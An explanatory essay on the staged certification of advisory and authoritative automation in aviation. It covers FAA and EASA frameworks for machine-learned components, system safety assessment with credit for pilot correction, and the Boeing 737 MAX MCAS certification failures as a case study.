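# Advisory and authoritative automation, and the staged certification of autonomy in safety-critical systems

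## Advice, command and the case for starting with advice

Automatic systems in aircraft, cars, trains, hospitals and nuclear power stations can be advisory or authoritative. An advisory system, such as a low-fuel warning, informs or recommends, while a human decides and carries out the action. An authoritative system, such as an airbag, selects and carries out an action without waiting for human consent, whether or not a human can override it. Engineers could build either version for many functions, so manufacturers and regulators must decide which goes into service first.

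The usual proposal is to begin with advice. Under staged certification, a regulator first approves a function in a role with little authority or low risk, then grants it more authority as evidence accumulates. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) plans for artificial intelligence (AI) in roughly this order. *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (AIN, 2024), an aviation news article, reports that EASA's roadmap starts with pilot assistance and "human-AI teaming" this decade and reaches fully autonomous airliners around 2050. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) offered no dates of its own. The case for starting with advice rests on several claims about pilots, evidence and regulators, and a person can accept some of them and reject others.

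### A traffic detector in four roles

Take a camera on the nose of a small aeroplane, with software that picks out other aircraft in the image. Camera-based traffic detection is one of the cockpit applications that EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) lists as newly possible with machine learning. EASA also expects drones to need machine learning, working on radar or camera data, before they can detect and avoid other traffic. So the same kind of detector could end up in very different roles:

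- (a) it displays other aircraft on a screen;
- (b) it recommends a turn;
- (c) it turns the aeroplane while the pilot watches;
- (d) it turns the aeroplane, and no pilot can intervene.

Roles (a) and (b) are advisory, and roles (c) and (d) are authoritative. Role (c) is supervised automation, which is authoritative automation that a human must watch and be ready to correct or replace. Role (d) is unsupervised automation, which no human has to watch while it performs its task. A detector can be unsupervised and still let the pilot intervene, for instance if she may read a chart while it works but can take the controls whenever she likes.

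The difference between (b) and (c) is whether the pilot must consent before the automation acts. If the aeroplane turns five seconds after the recommendation unless the pilot cancels, the automation has authority, because it acts even if she does nothing. If the aeroplane turns only after she presses "accept", the decision is still hers, although the automation moves the controls. The second design doesn't fit either definition perfectly, but in terms of authority it belongs with advice.

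Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four functions that designers can automate independently: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. In the detector, acquisition is capturing camera images and searching them for other aircraft. Analysis is estimating whether one of those aircraft will pass dangerously close. The decision is the choice of a turn, and the action is the movement of the control surfaces. Role (a) automates acquisition, plus some analysis if the screen marks a threat in red. Role (b) adds the decision, in the form of a proposal. Designers can also automate a later function without the earlier ones. An autopilot that holds a heading the pilot has set automates action, while the pilot still looks for traffic and chooses where to go.

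A similar cycle, with the steps observe, orient, decide and act, came from air-combat tactics in the Vietnam era. The National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014) applies it to flight, where the cycle may run once, for a change of heading, or thirty times a second inside a digital flight control system. Functions that fast have no useful advisory version, because no pilot could approve thirty decisions a second, so introducing them in stages would require stages of another kind.

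Knowing which of the four functions are automated doesn't fully describe a role. Roles (c) and (d) both automate all four but require completely different things of the pilot.

### The FAA's four categories

The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) sorts automation into four categories based on three questions. It builds on the numbered levels used by other bodies, such as SAE International's scale for driving automation.

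| Category | Can the automation perform the task? | Must the pilot monitor it? | Can the pilot perform the task? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistive | No | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes | No | No |

Assistive automation helps the pilot perform a task that remains the pilot's. Supervised automation performs the task, but the pilot must monitor it to recognise and correct bad behaviour or take over, so the design must keep the pilot able to do the task. Alternative automation needs no monitoring while it operates, but it may not work in all conditions, and the pilot performs the task where it doesn't. Autonomous automation leaves the pilot no means of performing the task, so the FAA concludes that it must reliably find and carry out the right behaviour in every possible operating condition.

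For avoiding traffic, roles (a) and (b) are assistive, role (c) is supervised and role (d) is autonomous. The pilot reading her chart has alternative automation.

These categories apply to individual tasks, not to whole aircraft. The FAA considers "autonomous aircraft" too broad a phrase to yield a set of requirements, and recommends breaking a large task such as navigation into smaller ones where necessary. For example, the designers of the 1976 F-16 fighter gave it relaxed stability, and the National Research Council notes that it needed a fourfold redundant analogue computer to stay in the air. The pilot couldn't take over the stabilising task, so it was autonomous by the FAA's definitions, even though the F-16 was a piloted aircraft.

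The traffic display in role (a) is a harder case because it involves two tasks, manoeuvring and looking for traffic. The display only assists with manoeuvring. In looking for traffic, the pilot backs up the detector if she must keep scanning the sky as before, but if the operating rules let her stop, the detector becomes alternative automation for that task, even though it does not operate the controls. The FAA distinguishes information automation (calculating, integrating and presenting) from control automation (moving some aspect of the flight), and says that the approval criteria differ with the type of task. It also lists automating "see-and-avoid", the pilot's traditional duty to look out for other aircraft and keep clear of them, among its open challenges.

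### What authority is not

*Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a white paper by Blanks, Cook and colleagues for the standards body ASTM, defines authority as the power to give orders or make decisions. It distinguishes this from responsibility, the duty to carry out a task, and accountability, the obligation to answer for what happened. An autopilot has authority over a narrow task, while the pilot in command remains accountable for the flight. Discussions of automation tend to confuse authority with three other things, which makes the case for staging hard to assess.

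Severity is the most important of them. Certifiers grade each failure condition, meaning the effect of a malfunction on the vehicle and its occupants, from minor to catastrophic. The worst condition to which a component can contribute sets its assurance level, which is how rigorously it must be developed and checked. Neither the grade nor the level depends directly on who moves the controls. The FAA lists software that calculates aircraft performance as an example of information automation. If that software gives the crew of a heavy airliner a take-off speed that is far too low, the aircraft may fail to climb away, even though the crew operates every control. A recommended turn can be just as dangerous in thick haze, because the pilot cannot see that it leads into the path of the other aircraft. By contrast, a cabin thermostat has complete authority over the heating but raises little concern.

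An automated system can be given authority under modest assurance requirements when little is at stake. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* suggests that for small uncrewed aircraft, level D, the second lowest of five assurance levels, may be appropriate even for systems that could lead to loss of control. It proposes gaining experience with AI on these aircraft, on experimental aircraft, and on functions whose failure would be minor before applying it to more critical functions. Staging by severity in this way can produce a different sequence from staging by authority. For example, a traffic detector might first have full command of a small drone over empty fields and only later advise the pilots of an airliner.

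Whether a system uses machine learning is separate from whether it advises or commands. The National Research Council recounts that at a safety competition in Paris in 1914, an aeroplane with a Sperry autopilot flew past steadily while both pilots stood on the wings. That was authoritative automation without a computer. The FAA describes how the latest standards for airborne collision avoidance use risk models developed through machine learning in place of algorithms that designers had built around scenarios. This changes how engineers derive the logic, but doesn't by itself determine whether the pilot or the automation flies the manoeuvre. The FAA accordingly wants problems between pilots and automation handled as human-factors problems, and as AI problems only where AI adds a risk that other automation lacks.

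Machine learning can make it harder to justify giving a system authority. EASA warns that machine learning alone may not always provide the necessary assurance for automatic decisions, which begin at Level 2 of its three AI levels. Blanks and colleagues observe that today's automation mostly has authority over fairly simple tasks that need little perception or judgement. Spotting a distant aircraft against cloud, by contrast, depends almost entirely on perception.

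A pilot can override an autopilot or an automatic trim system in flight, but until she does, the automation has authority. The National Research Council objected on similar grounds to a definition from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body for aviation standards, under which an autonomous aircraft is one that "does not allow" pilot intervention. The council preferred "does not require", since designers of unmanned aircraft normally let the operator intervene whenever there is contact. A pilot can therefore have the right to intervene without having a duty to monitor the system. The duty usually matters more to a certifier, because a safety argument that relies on the pilot needs her attention as well as her access to the controls.

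### Five premises

The case for starting with advice comes down to five premises.

1. The operator catches the automation's errors. When the detector raises a false alarm, the pilot looks out, sees empty sky and flies on. When it misses an aircraft, she may still find it on her own scan, although here nothing prompts her to look. The FAA credits pilots with resilience of this sort in general: they manage failures, environments and operations that the designer did not anticipate.

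2. Less proof therefore suffices at first. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the detector misses one aircraft in 100 and the pilot misses one in ten. Together they miss one in 1,000, provided their misses are independent, which low sun or haze could easily spoil. A detector with no pilot behind it would have to reach one in 1,000 alone. The FAA accepts the general connection, since it calls the automation category a significant factor in defining reliability requirements.

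3. Service as an adviser yields evidence for later authority. Each flight can leave a record of what the detector found, what it recommended and what the pilot did. The FAA values in-service data as a way of finding deficiencies quickly. A designer may also use such data for further training, on condition that every new version goes through safety assurance again. Moving from a good record as an adviser to permission to act is a further inference, and staging depends on it.

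4. Operators and regulators learn on the way. The FAA concedes that nobody has determined in advance what types of evidence would show AI to be safe, and it wants companies and its own staff to gain experience on specific projects. EASA published its first special condition for machine-learned systems in April 2022, and by May 2023 applications at its lowest level, assistance, were already going through certification for light aircraft.

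5. The intermediate stages are themselves safe. People fly in these aircraft while the evidence accumulates, possibly for decades, so a safe destination isn't enough.

The pilot's ability to catch errors and the lower burden of proof explain why a regulator might approve the detector early as an adviser, but not why it should later give the detector more authority. The case for moving to role (c) and then to (d) depends on the claims about evidence and learning, and on the pilot still being able to catch errors once the detector has acted. In role (b) she can reject a bad turn before it starts, whereas in role (c) the aeroplane is already turning when she notices, and she has to recognise the mistake and undo it in the time left.

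### The view that developers should skip the middle

Opponents of this sequence object mainly to role (c). They argue that partial automation is more dangerous than either a pilot flying unaided or automation that needs no watching, and that this stage should therefore be skipped. A good supervised system takes away the pilot's practice and gives her long stretches with nothing to correct. When it fails, probably in an already difficult situation, she has seconds to understand what happened. Making the system more reliable worsens this problem up to a point, because the rarer the failures, the less ready she is for the next one.

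The FAA's own list of challenges includes many of the points behind this argument. Automation may reduce workload in normal operations but increase it in demanding ones, including when pilots manage failures. Pilots' proficiency at a task depends on how often they perform it. More automation brings more potential for over-reliance, and traditional methods of assessing system failures do not consider the range of pilot behaviour. The FAA does not conclude from these challenges that developers should skip a stage.

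Some opponents of staging accept the display and the recommended turn and object only to supervised control. Others distrust advice as well because of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss what the automation failed to report, without adequate checking. Under either view, engineers would have to show that nobody needs to watch the detector before it first took command, using simulators, test flights and perhaps drones over empty ground. Supporters of staging think nobody can produce that proof without service experience. Opponents reply that supervised service measures how well a pilot and a detector work together, although the detector will later have to work alone.

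The FAA has not committed itself to either route. Head (2025) reported in The Air Current that Kathy Abbott, the agency's chief scientific and technical advisor for flight deck human factors, had stressed that its document was a framework and deliberately not a roadmap. It does not assume a timetable, a progression towards autonomy, or that the industry should aim for full autonomy in every case, since nobody has conclusively established that autonomy is always safer. A detector that only ever displays traffic can therefore be a finished product.

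## How the operator's role changes the proof required

Before an airliner can carry the traffic detector in any role, its manufacturer must put the detector through a system safety assessment. In the United States, section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations governs this assessment for transport aircraft, and the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one acceptable way to comply. EASA uses harmonised terms. The assessment grades the effects of a system failure regardless of who moves the controls, but the pilot's role can change the grade.

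### From functions to numbers

Engineers first list the functions of the aircraft and its systems, then work out how each function could be lost or malfunction. This functional hazard assessment comes early in the project, and it can be simple even for a complicated system. The FAA's example is equipment that predicts windshear, a sudden change of wind that is dangerous near the ground. The software may be complex, but the equipment's possible failures are false alerts, misleading information and loss of the ability to predict.

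The engineers then grade each failure condition by its effects on the aircraft, the crew and everyone else. Each grade has a permitted probability and an assurance level.

| Severity | Typical effects | Permitted probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slight increase in crew workload | 1 in 1,000 | D |
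| Major | Significant increase in workload, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |

The probabilities are upper limits, and the FAA treats them as orders of magnitude. The letters come from industry standards. SAE's ARP4754 assigns them to aircraft functions and systems, RTCA's DO-178 to software, and DO-254 to electronic hardware.

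The last two columns deal with different problems. A failure probability suits a part that breaks or wears out, whereas a software error is present from the first flight and shows up whenever the inputs that trigger it occur. Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that the software standards deliberately avoid failure probabilities and rely on a disciplined process for finding and correcting errors. Pai expects machine-learned components to need both a level and a probability. A trained network can give wrong answers for some fraction of new images even when its code has no errors.

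The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems. That gave a target of one in ten million for all system failures combined. Checking the total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the target equally among them, which gave one in a billion for each. The FAA does not treat meeting this figure as sufficient. If experience shows that a catastrophic failure can happen, the design is unacceptable even if the calculation is favourable, and no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely.

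The kind of evidence changes with the grade as well. For a minor condition, an appraisal of the design and installation usually suffices, without calculations. For a major one, the FAA will usually accept a good service record from similar equipment, if the applicant can show that the equipment is in fact similar. Hazardous and catastrophic conditions normally require a detailed analysis that is partly numerical. A change of one or two grades can therefore greatly affect the cost of certification.

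### Credit for the pilot

When engineers grade a failure, the FAA lets them count the crew's ability to recognise it and limit its effects. The crew's corrective action must not require exceptional skill or strength, or interfere with other safety tasks. Applicants also may not substitute crew action for proper design. The FAA lists eleven fail-safe design techniques, including crew procedures, and warns that a single technique is seldom enough.

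The FAA considers it infeasible to put probabilities on crew errors, so the applicant doesn't multiply the chance that the system fails by the chance that the pilot misses the failure. Instead, if the crew can recognise the indications and the response doesn't overload them, the applicant may treat the correction as satisfactorily accomplished, which effectively sets the chance of pilot error to zero in the calculation.

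Credit for pilots' corrective action can greatly reduce the proof required. Without it, a failure that would destroy the aircraft if nobody corrected it is classed as catastrophic. It may occur only once in a billion flight hours, no single fault may cause it, and the software behind it needs level A. If the applicant persuades the FAA that pilots will correct the failure with some effort, it is classed as major, so it may occur once in 100,000 hours and the software needs only level C. For the risk of losing the aircraft to stay at one in a billion per flight hour, pilots could fail to correct it only once in 10,000 occurrences. Nobody has to demonstrate that rate, and a simulator trial with a few dozen pilots would be far too small to demonstrate it.

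The FAA tells applicants to consider what happens if the crew respond late or not at all. If the outcome would be severe, the failure can count as an "unsafe system operating condition", which brings requirements for alerts and for evaluating the crew's response. These requirements are a safeguard, but they concern the quality of the warning and don't automatically restore the higher grade.

The FAA observes in its plans for artificial intelligence that responsibility shifts from the operator to the system designer as automation takes over human tasks. Some of that burden moves back to the operator when the safety case takes credit for crew action. The designer then has to prove less about the machine because the case also relies on a claim about what the crew will do.

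### The detector as a display and as a command

The grades below are illustrative, since a real applicant would settle them with the FAA for a particular aircraft and operation.

If the display fails to show another aircraft, the pilots still have their main protection, because they are scanning the sky and air traffic control is separating traffic. That is plausibly a minor failure. If the display shows an aircraft that isn't there, the pilots spend some time searching for it, which is also minor unless false alarms are frequent enough to add seriously to workload.

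Both grades assume that the pilots keep looking out. If the airline lets them stop because the display is so good, a missed aircraft can lead to a collision, even though the software and screen haven't changed. The detector has become a protective system, and the FAA allows applicants to account for how often the danger arises. Suppose a collision course that nothing else would resolve occurs once in 100,000 flight hours. The detector could then miss one such aircraft in 10,000 and still keep collisions to one in a billion hours, provided its misses were unrelated to the conditions that produced the danger.

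Giving the detector authority to turn the aircraft makes little difference when it misses traffic, because pilots who are still scanning are about as well placed as they were with the display. A false detection becomes more dangerous, because the airliner now turns to avoid traffic that isn't there. In an empty sky, a sharp turn might injure passengers who are standing, which would be graded major. Beside parallel traffic or a hillside, it could cause a collision, and the applicant would have to grade it catastrophic unless something stopped the turn in time.

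The pilot seems unlikely to be a reliable safeguard against a false turn. She can feel the turn, but a justified turn feels the same. To know that this one is false, she has to establish that no other aircraft is there while her own is already manoeuvring. Other safeguards look more promising, such as limiting the angle of bank or making the detector wait until radar confirms the target. Waiting for radar would reduce false turns but increase missed detections, so the designer would have to decide which error the aircraft can better tolerate.

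Pai works through a real assessment of a similar device, a camera that recognises "No Entry" signs at airports and warns a taxiing crew. Loss or malfunction of the alert is classed as minor because the pilots' own lookout remains the main barrier, and the limit is one such failure per 1,000 flight hours. The system can also brake the aircraft automatically, but Pai excludes that function and notes that the focus on assisting pilots affects the severity grade.

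In this example, having the software advise the pilot rather than brake automatically lowers the reliability that the detector needs, but it also leaves less time to recognise a sign. The design assumes a taxiing speed of about 15 metres per second, a detection range of up to 85 metres, and a pilot who reacts in three seconds. The aircraft covers about 46 metres in those three seconds and needs another 20 to stop at the assumed maximum braking. That leaves about 19 metres, or a little over one second, for the software to recognise the sign. With automatic braking, the software could use most of the pilot's three seconds to analyse more images.

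### Misleading information

Showing a real aircraft on the wrong side is a worse failure for the traffic display than missing an aircraft or showing one that does not exist. If the display shows an aircraft on the left when it is on the right, the crew may turn towards it while trying to avoid it.

Some purely advisory displays need a high assurance level because they can give pilots misleading information. When a screen goes blank, the pilots know they have lost it and can use something else, but a plausible wrong reading gives them no such cue. In cloud, for example, pilots depend on the attitude display to tell them whether the wings are level. If both pilots' displays showed the same false bank, the crew could fly a healthy aircraft into the ground while correctly following their instruments. Under the FAA's definitions that failure is catastrophic, so the software that could cause it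 belongs at level A, even though it moves no control surface.

The FAA treats warnings similarly. If a failure would be catastrophic when the crew don't know about it, the FAA requires the combination of the failure and the missing warning to be extremely improbable. It also treats loss of the warning alone as a failure condition, which it classifies as major unless the applicant can show otherwise.

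Advisory automation requires less proof when the pilot has another way to discover that the advice is wrong and enough time to use it. If the display is her only source for the information she would need to check the advice, her authority to ignore it doesn't reduce the severity of an error.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was authoritative automation whose approval depended on how pilots would respond if it went wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined that approval in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

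The 737 MAX's engines were larger than its predecessor's and tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing added MCAS to counter this. With the flaps retracted and the autopilot off, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down whenever either of two sensors measured too high an angle of attack. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS acted again five seconds later if the sensor reading stayed high.

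Boeing rated the hazard of MCAS moving the stabiliser to the limit of its authority without cause as major in normal flight. It assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, could counter it with the ordinary controls, and would follow the memorised runaway-stabiliser procedure if it continued, which includes cutting electrical power to the trim with two cutout switches. It also assumed that the pilot would take "immediate action" to relieve the extra force on the controls. That phrase came from FAA flight-test guidance, and the passage Boeing relied on did not specify a time in seconds.

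Boeing did test the grade with pilots in a simulator. The engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have, and the pilots saw the trim wheel turning, felt the forces on the column and noticed the nose dropping. But the engineers did not simulate the sensor fault that could cause this. A false angle-of-attack reading also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produces alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The trial therefore tested whether pilots could handle a runaway stabiliser when nothing else seemed wrong.

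On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than its counterpart. The captain's stick shaker started as the aircraft lifted its nose for take-off, and his speed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. In the last six minutes, an automatic system pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew opposed it each time but did not fully counter the last few movements. All 189 people on board died.

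Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on the previous flight. After several trim movements, they worked out that the trim was running by itself and used the cutout switches. The captain then switched the trim power back on, the problem returned, and he cut the power again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 developed an error of about 59 degrees. The crew knew of the cutout switches and apparently used them, but by then the aircraft was badly out of trim, and they had to keep pulling to hold the nose up. The recorded data suggest that the trim power was on again shortly before impact. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

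Three flights are too few to establish a failure rate, but two losses in three is far above one in 10,000. The crew that landed safely also took several cycles to diagnose the problem, so their flight doesn't support the assumption either. The grade also affected the design, because the ban on single failures applies to catastrophic conditions. If Boeing had given pilots no credit for responding correctly and graded the condition as catastrophic, it could not have defended a design in which one faulty sensor could set off MCAS.

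The NTSB worked from preliminary accident reports and concentrated on the certification process. Robert Sumwalt, then chairman of the NTSB, said that neither crew had responded as Boeing and the FAA expected. In September 2019 the board made seven recommendations to the FAA:

- require Boeing to reconsider its assumptions about pilots' responses on the 737 MAX, taking account of every alert that might accompany a failure, and to change the design, procedures or training where necessary;
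- require the same of manufacturers of other US-certified transport aircraft;
- tell foreign regulators about the problem;
- develop robust methods for validating assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures;
- write those methods into its regulations and guidance;
- develop design standards for diagnostic tools that show pilots which action comes first;
- require such tools on transport aircraft.

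### What has changed since

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 directs the FAA to review and update its requirements and guidance on human factors and on the design of the interface between aircraft and pilot, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. Section 115 also led the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and of how long pilots take to respond to them.

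The FAA revised section 25.1309 in August 2024 and replaced the 1988 guidance that Boeing had used for the MAX. Under the new guidance, an applicant whose case depends on a crew response should verify that the system gives the necessary indication in all relevant conditions, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act successfully and in time. The FAA tells applicants to consult pilots and human-factors specialists, and to consider what happens if the crew do the wrong thing or nothing. Where pilots may not respond in time, the applicant has to work out which tasks or systems need to change.

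An applicant who followed this guidance would find it harder to repeat the MCAS assessment. They would have to support the words "immediate action" with service experience or human-factors evaluation, and explicitly address response time. The FAA also notes that the number of failure conditions may affect how well a crew performs, which partly addresses the NTSB's point about simultaneous alerts.

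The reform keeps the basic method, though. The guidance sets no standard response time in seconds, and applicants may propose other ways of meeting the rule. The FAA still considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to crew error, and an applicant may still count a correction as done if it is recognisable and manageable. The reform raises the standard of evidence for giving a pilot full credit, but it doesn't introduce partial credit for a pilot who usually succeeds. It therefore doesn't close the gap that the FAA acknowledged in 2025 over the range of pilot behaviour.

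Manufacturers have been working on parts of this through their trade body, the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA). GAMA (2023) reviewed the human-factors recommendations that followed the accidents and added 15 more, on topics including crew assumptions and pilot response time. A method for predicting crew errors followed in December 2024, according to the publications list of GAMA's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group*. A year later the group sent regulators in the United States, Europe, Canada and Brazil GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025), which proposes how to choose representative pilots for certification trials. The choice matters a lot for a failure like that of MCAS, because a company test pilot who expects a trim fault will probably recognise it sooner than an airline pilot with a shaking control column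 and two airspeed readings that disagree.

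## The stages set out by European and American aviation regulators

System safety assessment developed around components whose behaviour engineers specify in advance. EASA and the FAA intend to keep using it for components that learn from examples, and both are working out what to add. EASA has the more detailed plan, centred on Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, published in March 2024 to give applicants an early view of what the agency may expect. The guidance isn't binding, but EASA can apply it to a particular project. According to its roadmap, EASA had already applied earlier concept papers in this way by 2023, through special conditions, which set requirements for features that the ordinary rules don't cover.

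### Who decides, who acts and who can override

EASA begins with the four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished, then considers how far a human directs or oversees the system. Issue 2 divides applications into three levels, each split into A and B. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also describes a Level 0, for systems that gather and analyse information without interacting directly with a user or feeding into a decision.

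| Level | Who decides | Who acts | What the human can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nobody, since the output has no link to a decision | Nobody | Has no direct contact with the system |
| 1A, augmentation | Human, with better information | Human | Ignore the information |
| 1B, assistance | Human, with options from the system | Human | Reject every option |
| 2A, cooperation | Human, or the system under the human's direction | System | Check every decision and intervene in every action |
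| 2B, collaboration | Human and system share decisions | Human and system share tasks | Intervene in every action |
| 3A, safeguarded | System | System | Override the system when an alert shows that safety requires it |
| 3B, non-supervised | System | System | Nothing, as no human takes part |

The traffic display is at Level 1A, and EASA gives an enhanced flight-deck traffic display as an example of that level. A detector that recommends a turn is at Level 1B. If the aeroplane turns automatically while the pilot watches, the detector is at Level 2A, and if there is no pilot anywhere, it is at Level 3B. A system is at Level 3A if an operator oversees a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight when an alert sounds.

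EASA's Level 2A includes both systems that act unless the pilot intervenes and systems that are closer to advisers. One of EASA's examples is a system that decides, at the height where the pilot must either land or climb away, to continue an automatic landing. It proceeds unless the pilot abandons the landing, so this is supervised automation. Another example is an assistant that sets the aircraft up for its approach, which is closer to advice because it waits for the pilot to decide on the approach. EASA assigns Level 1B to a radio assistant that suggests a frequency for the pilot to accept or amend. A detector that turns the aeroplane only after the pilot presses "accept" could arguably go in either level, and EASA tells applicants in doubt to assume the higher one.

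EASA describes the pilot at Level 2A as having "full" authority, even over a system that decides and acts by itself, meaning that the design lets the pilot cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. This definition doesn't address whether the pilot would notice a wrong turn in time to intervene.

At Level 3A the operator doesn't watch continuously and steps in when alerted, so something other than the operator has to detect problems. A camera that has stopped sending images can easily trigger an alert, but a detector that misses an aircraft usually won't, because its output is the same as for an empty sky.

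A system's AI level reflects its highest capability and stays the same throughout a flight. Only systems with a learned component have an AI level, so a conventional autopilot has none, however much authority it has. EASA warns applicants against splitting a system into small functions when classifying it, because a minor function that nobody was meant to supervise could give the whole system too high a level. The FAA's four categories apply to individual tasks, so anyone comparing the two schemes has to specify the task.

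EASA derived its levels from industry's forecasts. Most manufacturers plan to start with assisting functions, move on to what EASA calls human-AI teaming, and later seek more autonomy for the machine. The levels follow that order, but EASA classifies a product by what it can do and does not consider whether it has already been in service at a lower level. A manufacturer could in principle apply at Level 2A with a product that had never been used in an advisory role.

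### What a learned component has to show

The additional requirements for learned components begin at Level 1. The FAA explains that existing methods fall short because engineers can't trace requirements through a trained neural network. In conventional design, engineers start with what the aircraft must do, derive requirements for each system and component, and can explain how each requirement serves the one above it. An engineer can require a neural network used as a traffic detector to find a light aircraft at a certain distance, but can't point to the numbers inside the network that meet the requirement. Possible failures are also harder to analyse, since the component's anomalous behaviour may be impossible to identify beforehand.

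EASA proposes to fill the gap with learning assurance, the planned work that shows that a machine-learned component meets its requirements, generalises and is robust. Much of the scrutiny moves from the code to the data. For the traffic detector, the work would go roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer declares the operational design domain, meaning the conditions under which the detector is designed to work. These might include visibility, the height of the sun, the size of other aircraft and their closing speed.
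2. Engineers collect images that represent those conditions, label the aircraft in them, and divide the images into three separate sets. They use the training and validation sets while building the model, and keep the test set for checking it.
3. They measure the trained model's performance on the test images, and examine how it behaves under small disturbances and in adverse conditions.
4. They convert the model into software for the aircraft's computer and test it again, because compressing a network or moving it to different hardware can change its answers.
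5. In service, monitors check that the images still fall within the declared conditions and that the detector's confidence is high enough. The aircraft records data so that engineers can check whether the assumptions behind the design still hold.

One of the most difficult objectives is to provide a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the detector may do on new images than it did during development. Good test results indicate how the detector will do in flight only if the test images resemble those it will receive there. If engineers collected very few pictures of white gliders over snow, the average score could be excellent even if the detector missed most of those gliders.

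### What EASA adds as authority grows

Most of what EASA describes as new at the higher levels concerns the people who use the system. At Level 1A, EASA thinks existing flight-deck design rules are enough because it doesn't expect the automation to change how pilots work. For a traffic display, that expectation is correct only as long as pilots keep looking out of the window as much as before.

At Level 1B the system must give explanations that are clear, arrive in time, and let the pilot judge whether its recommendations are appropriate. EASA accepts that reading an explanation takes attention, so designers have to choose how much detail to give. The detector might show the camera image with the other aircraft outlined, rather than only the words "turn right", so that the pilot has something to check against the view outside.

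The objectives for Level 2 go much further. EASA wants the system, among other things, to:

- maintain its own representation of the situation and strengthen the pilot's awareness of it;
- ask the pilot to cross-check a decision where procedures require validation;
- tolerate the pilot's errors and give her opportunities to detect them;
- diagnose failures, propose a solution and help her carry it out;
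- recognise possible misunderstandings, if it communicates in ordinary speech.

EASA's Level 2B, collaboration, involves shared awareness of the situation and real-time reallocation of tasks, which Level 2A, cooperation, does not. In EASA's example of collaboration, the system manages the aircraft's speed during a descent while the pilot manages its attitude and trim. Other Level 2 objectives have the system check the pilot, reversing the usual arrangement. The system should be able to detect when the pilot is making poor decisions under time pressure, then alert and assist her.

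Hardly any of these additions directly concern whether the detector has found a real aircraft. A manufacturer that moves the detector from Level 1B to Level 2A has to do considerably more work on the interface and on handling errors, but the proof required for the network itself increases mainly if the assurance level rises.

EASA also expects Levels 1A, 1B and 2A to fit within existing European certification rules. Level 2B would need new guidance, and possibly changes to the certification specifications, because the human gives up some authority over decisions. So in EASA's plan, the step from advice to a command the pilot can override requires less new regulation than the next step, to collaboration. People who consider supervised automation the most dangerous stage would object, since they think the difficult change has already happened at Level 2A.

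EASA does address one of their concerns, over-reliance, but its objective in Issue 2 required applicants to ensure that the system "bears no risk" of creating it, which, taken literally, nobody could demonstrate. Waller's November 2025 presentation, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, shows the agency moving over-reliance from the ethics assessment to human factors. That seems a better place for it, because human-factors specialists can measure how often pilots accept bad advice. EASA told the Asia-Pacific authorities in 2026 that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations.

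### Limits on what can go wrong

EASA also stages approval by criticality. In Issue 2, it initially limits learned components in aircraft to assurance levels C and D, which excludes anything that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic failure condition. In air traffic management, the limit is the two lowest of four software levels. Unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled examples, may be used only at level D. Issue 2 doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, or models that keep learning after approval.

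EASA says it set these limits because it has little experience with its guidance in operation and does not yet anticipate a way to comply with some objectives at the highest levels. Applicants also can't lower the assurance level of items within the learned part of the system, although designers of conventional systems can sometimes justify a lower level by adding independent protection. EASA will revisit the restriction once it has more experience with machine learning, but doesn't specify how much it needs. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying that it set these boundaries deliberately, while allowing low-risk applications to advance faster.

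EASA describes the AI level and the assurance level as "rather independent". A learned component in an attitude display could be at Level 1A and still fall outside the limits, because a false reading in cloud can cause a crash. A small drone's learned autopilot could need only modest assurance even at Level 3.

On a crewed airliner, the assurance level an automated system needs depends partly on how far certifiers rely on pilots to correct its errors. If they accept that pilots would reliably stop a false turn, a detector that turns the aeroplane by itself might need only level C, which is within EASA's limit. Otherwise it could need level A, which EASA would not initially accept. The limit therefore pushes airliner manufacturers towards systems that only advise the pilot, or towards supervised automation justified by a claim that the pilot will catch its errors. Certifiers accepted such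 a claim for MCAS, and it failed badly.

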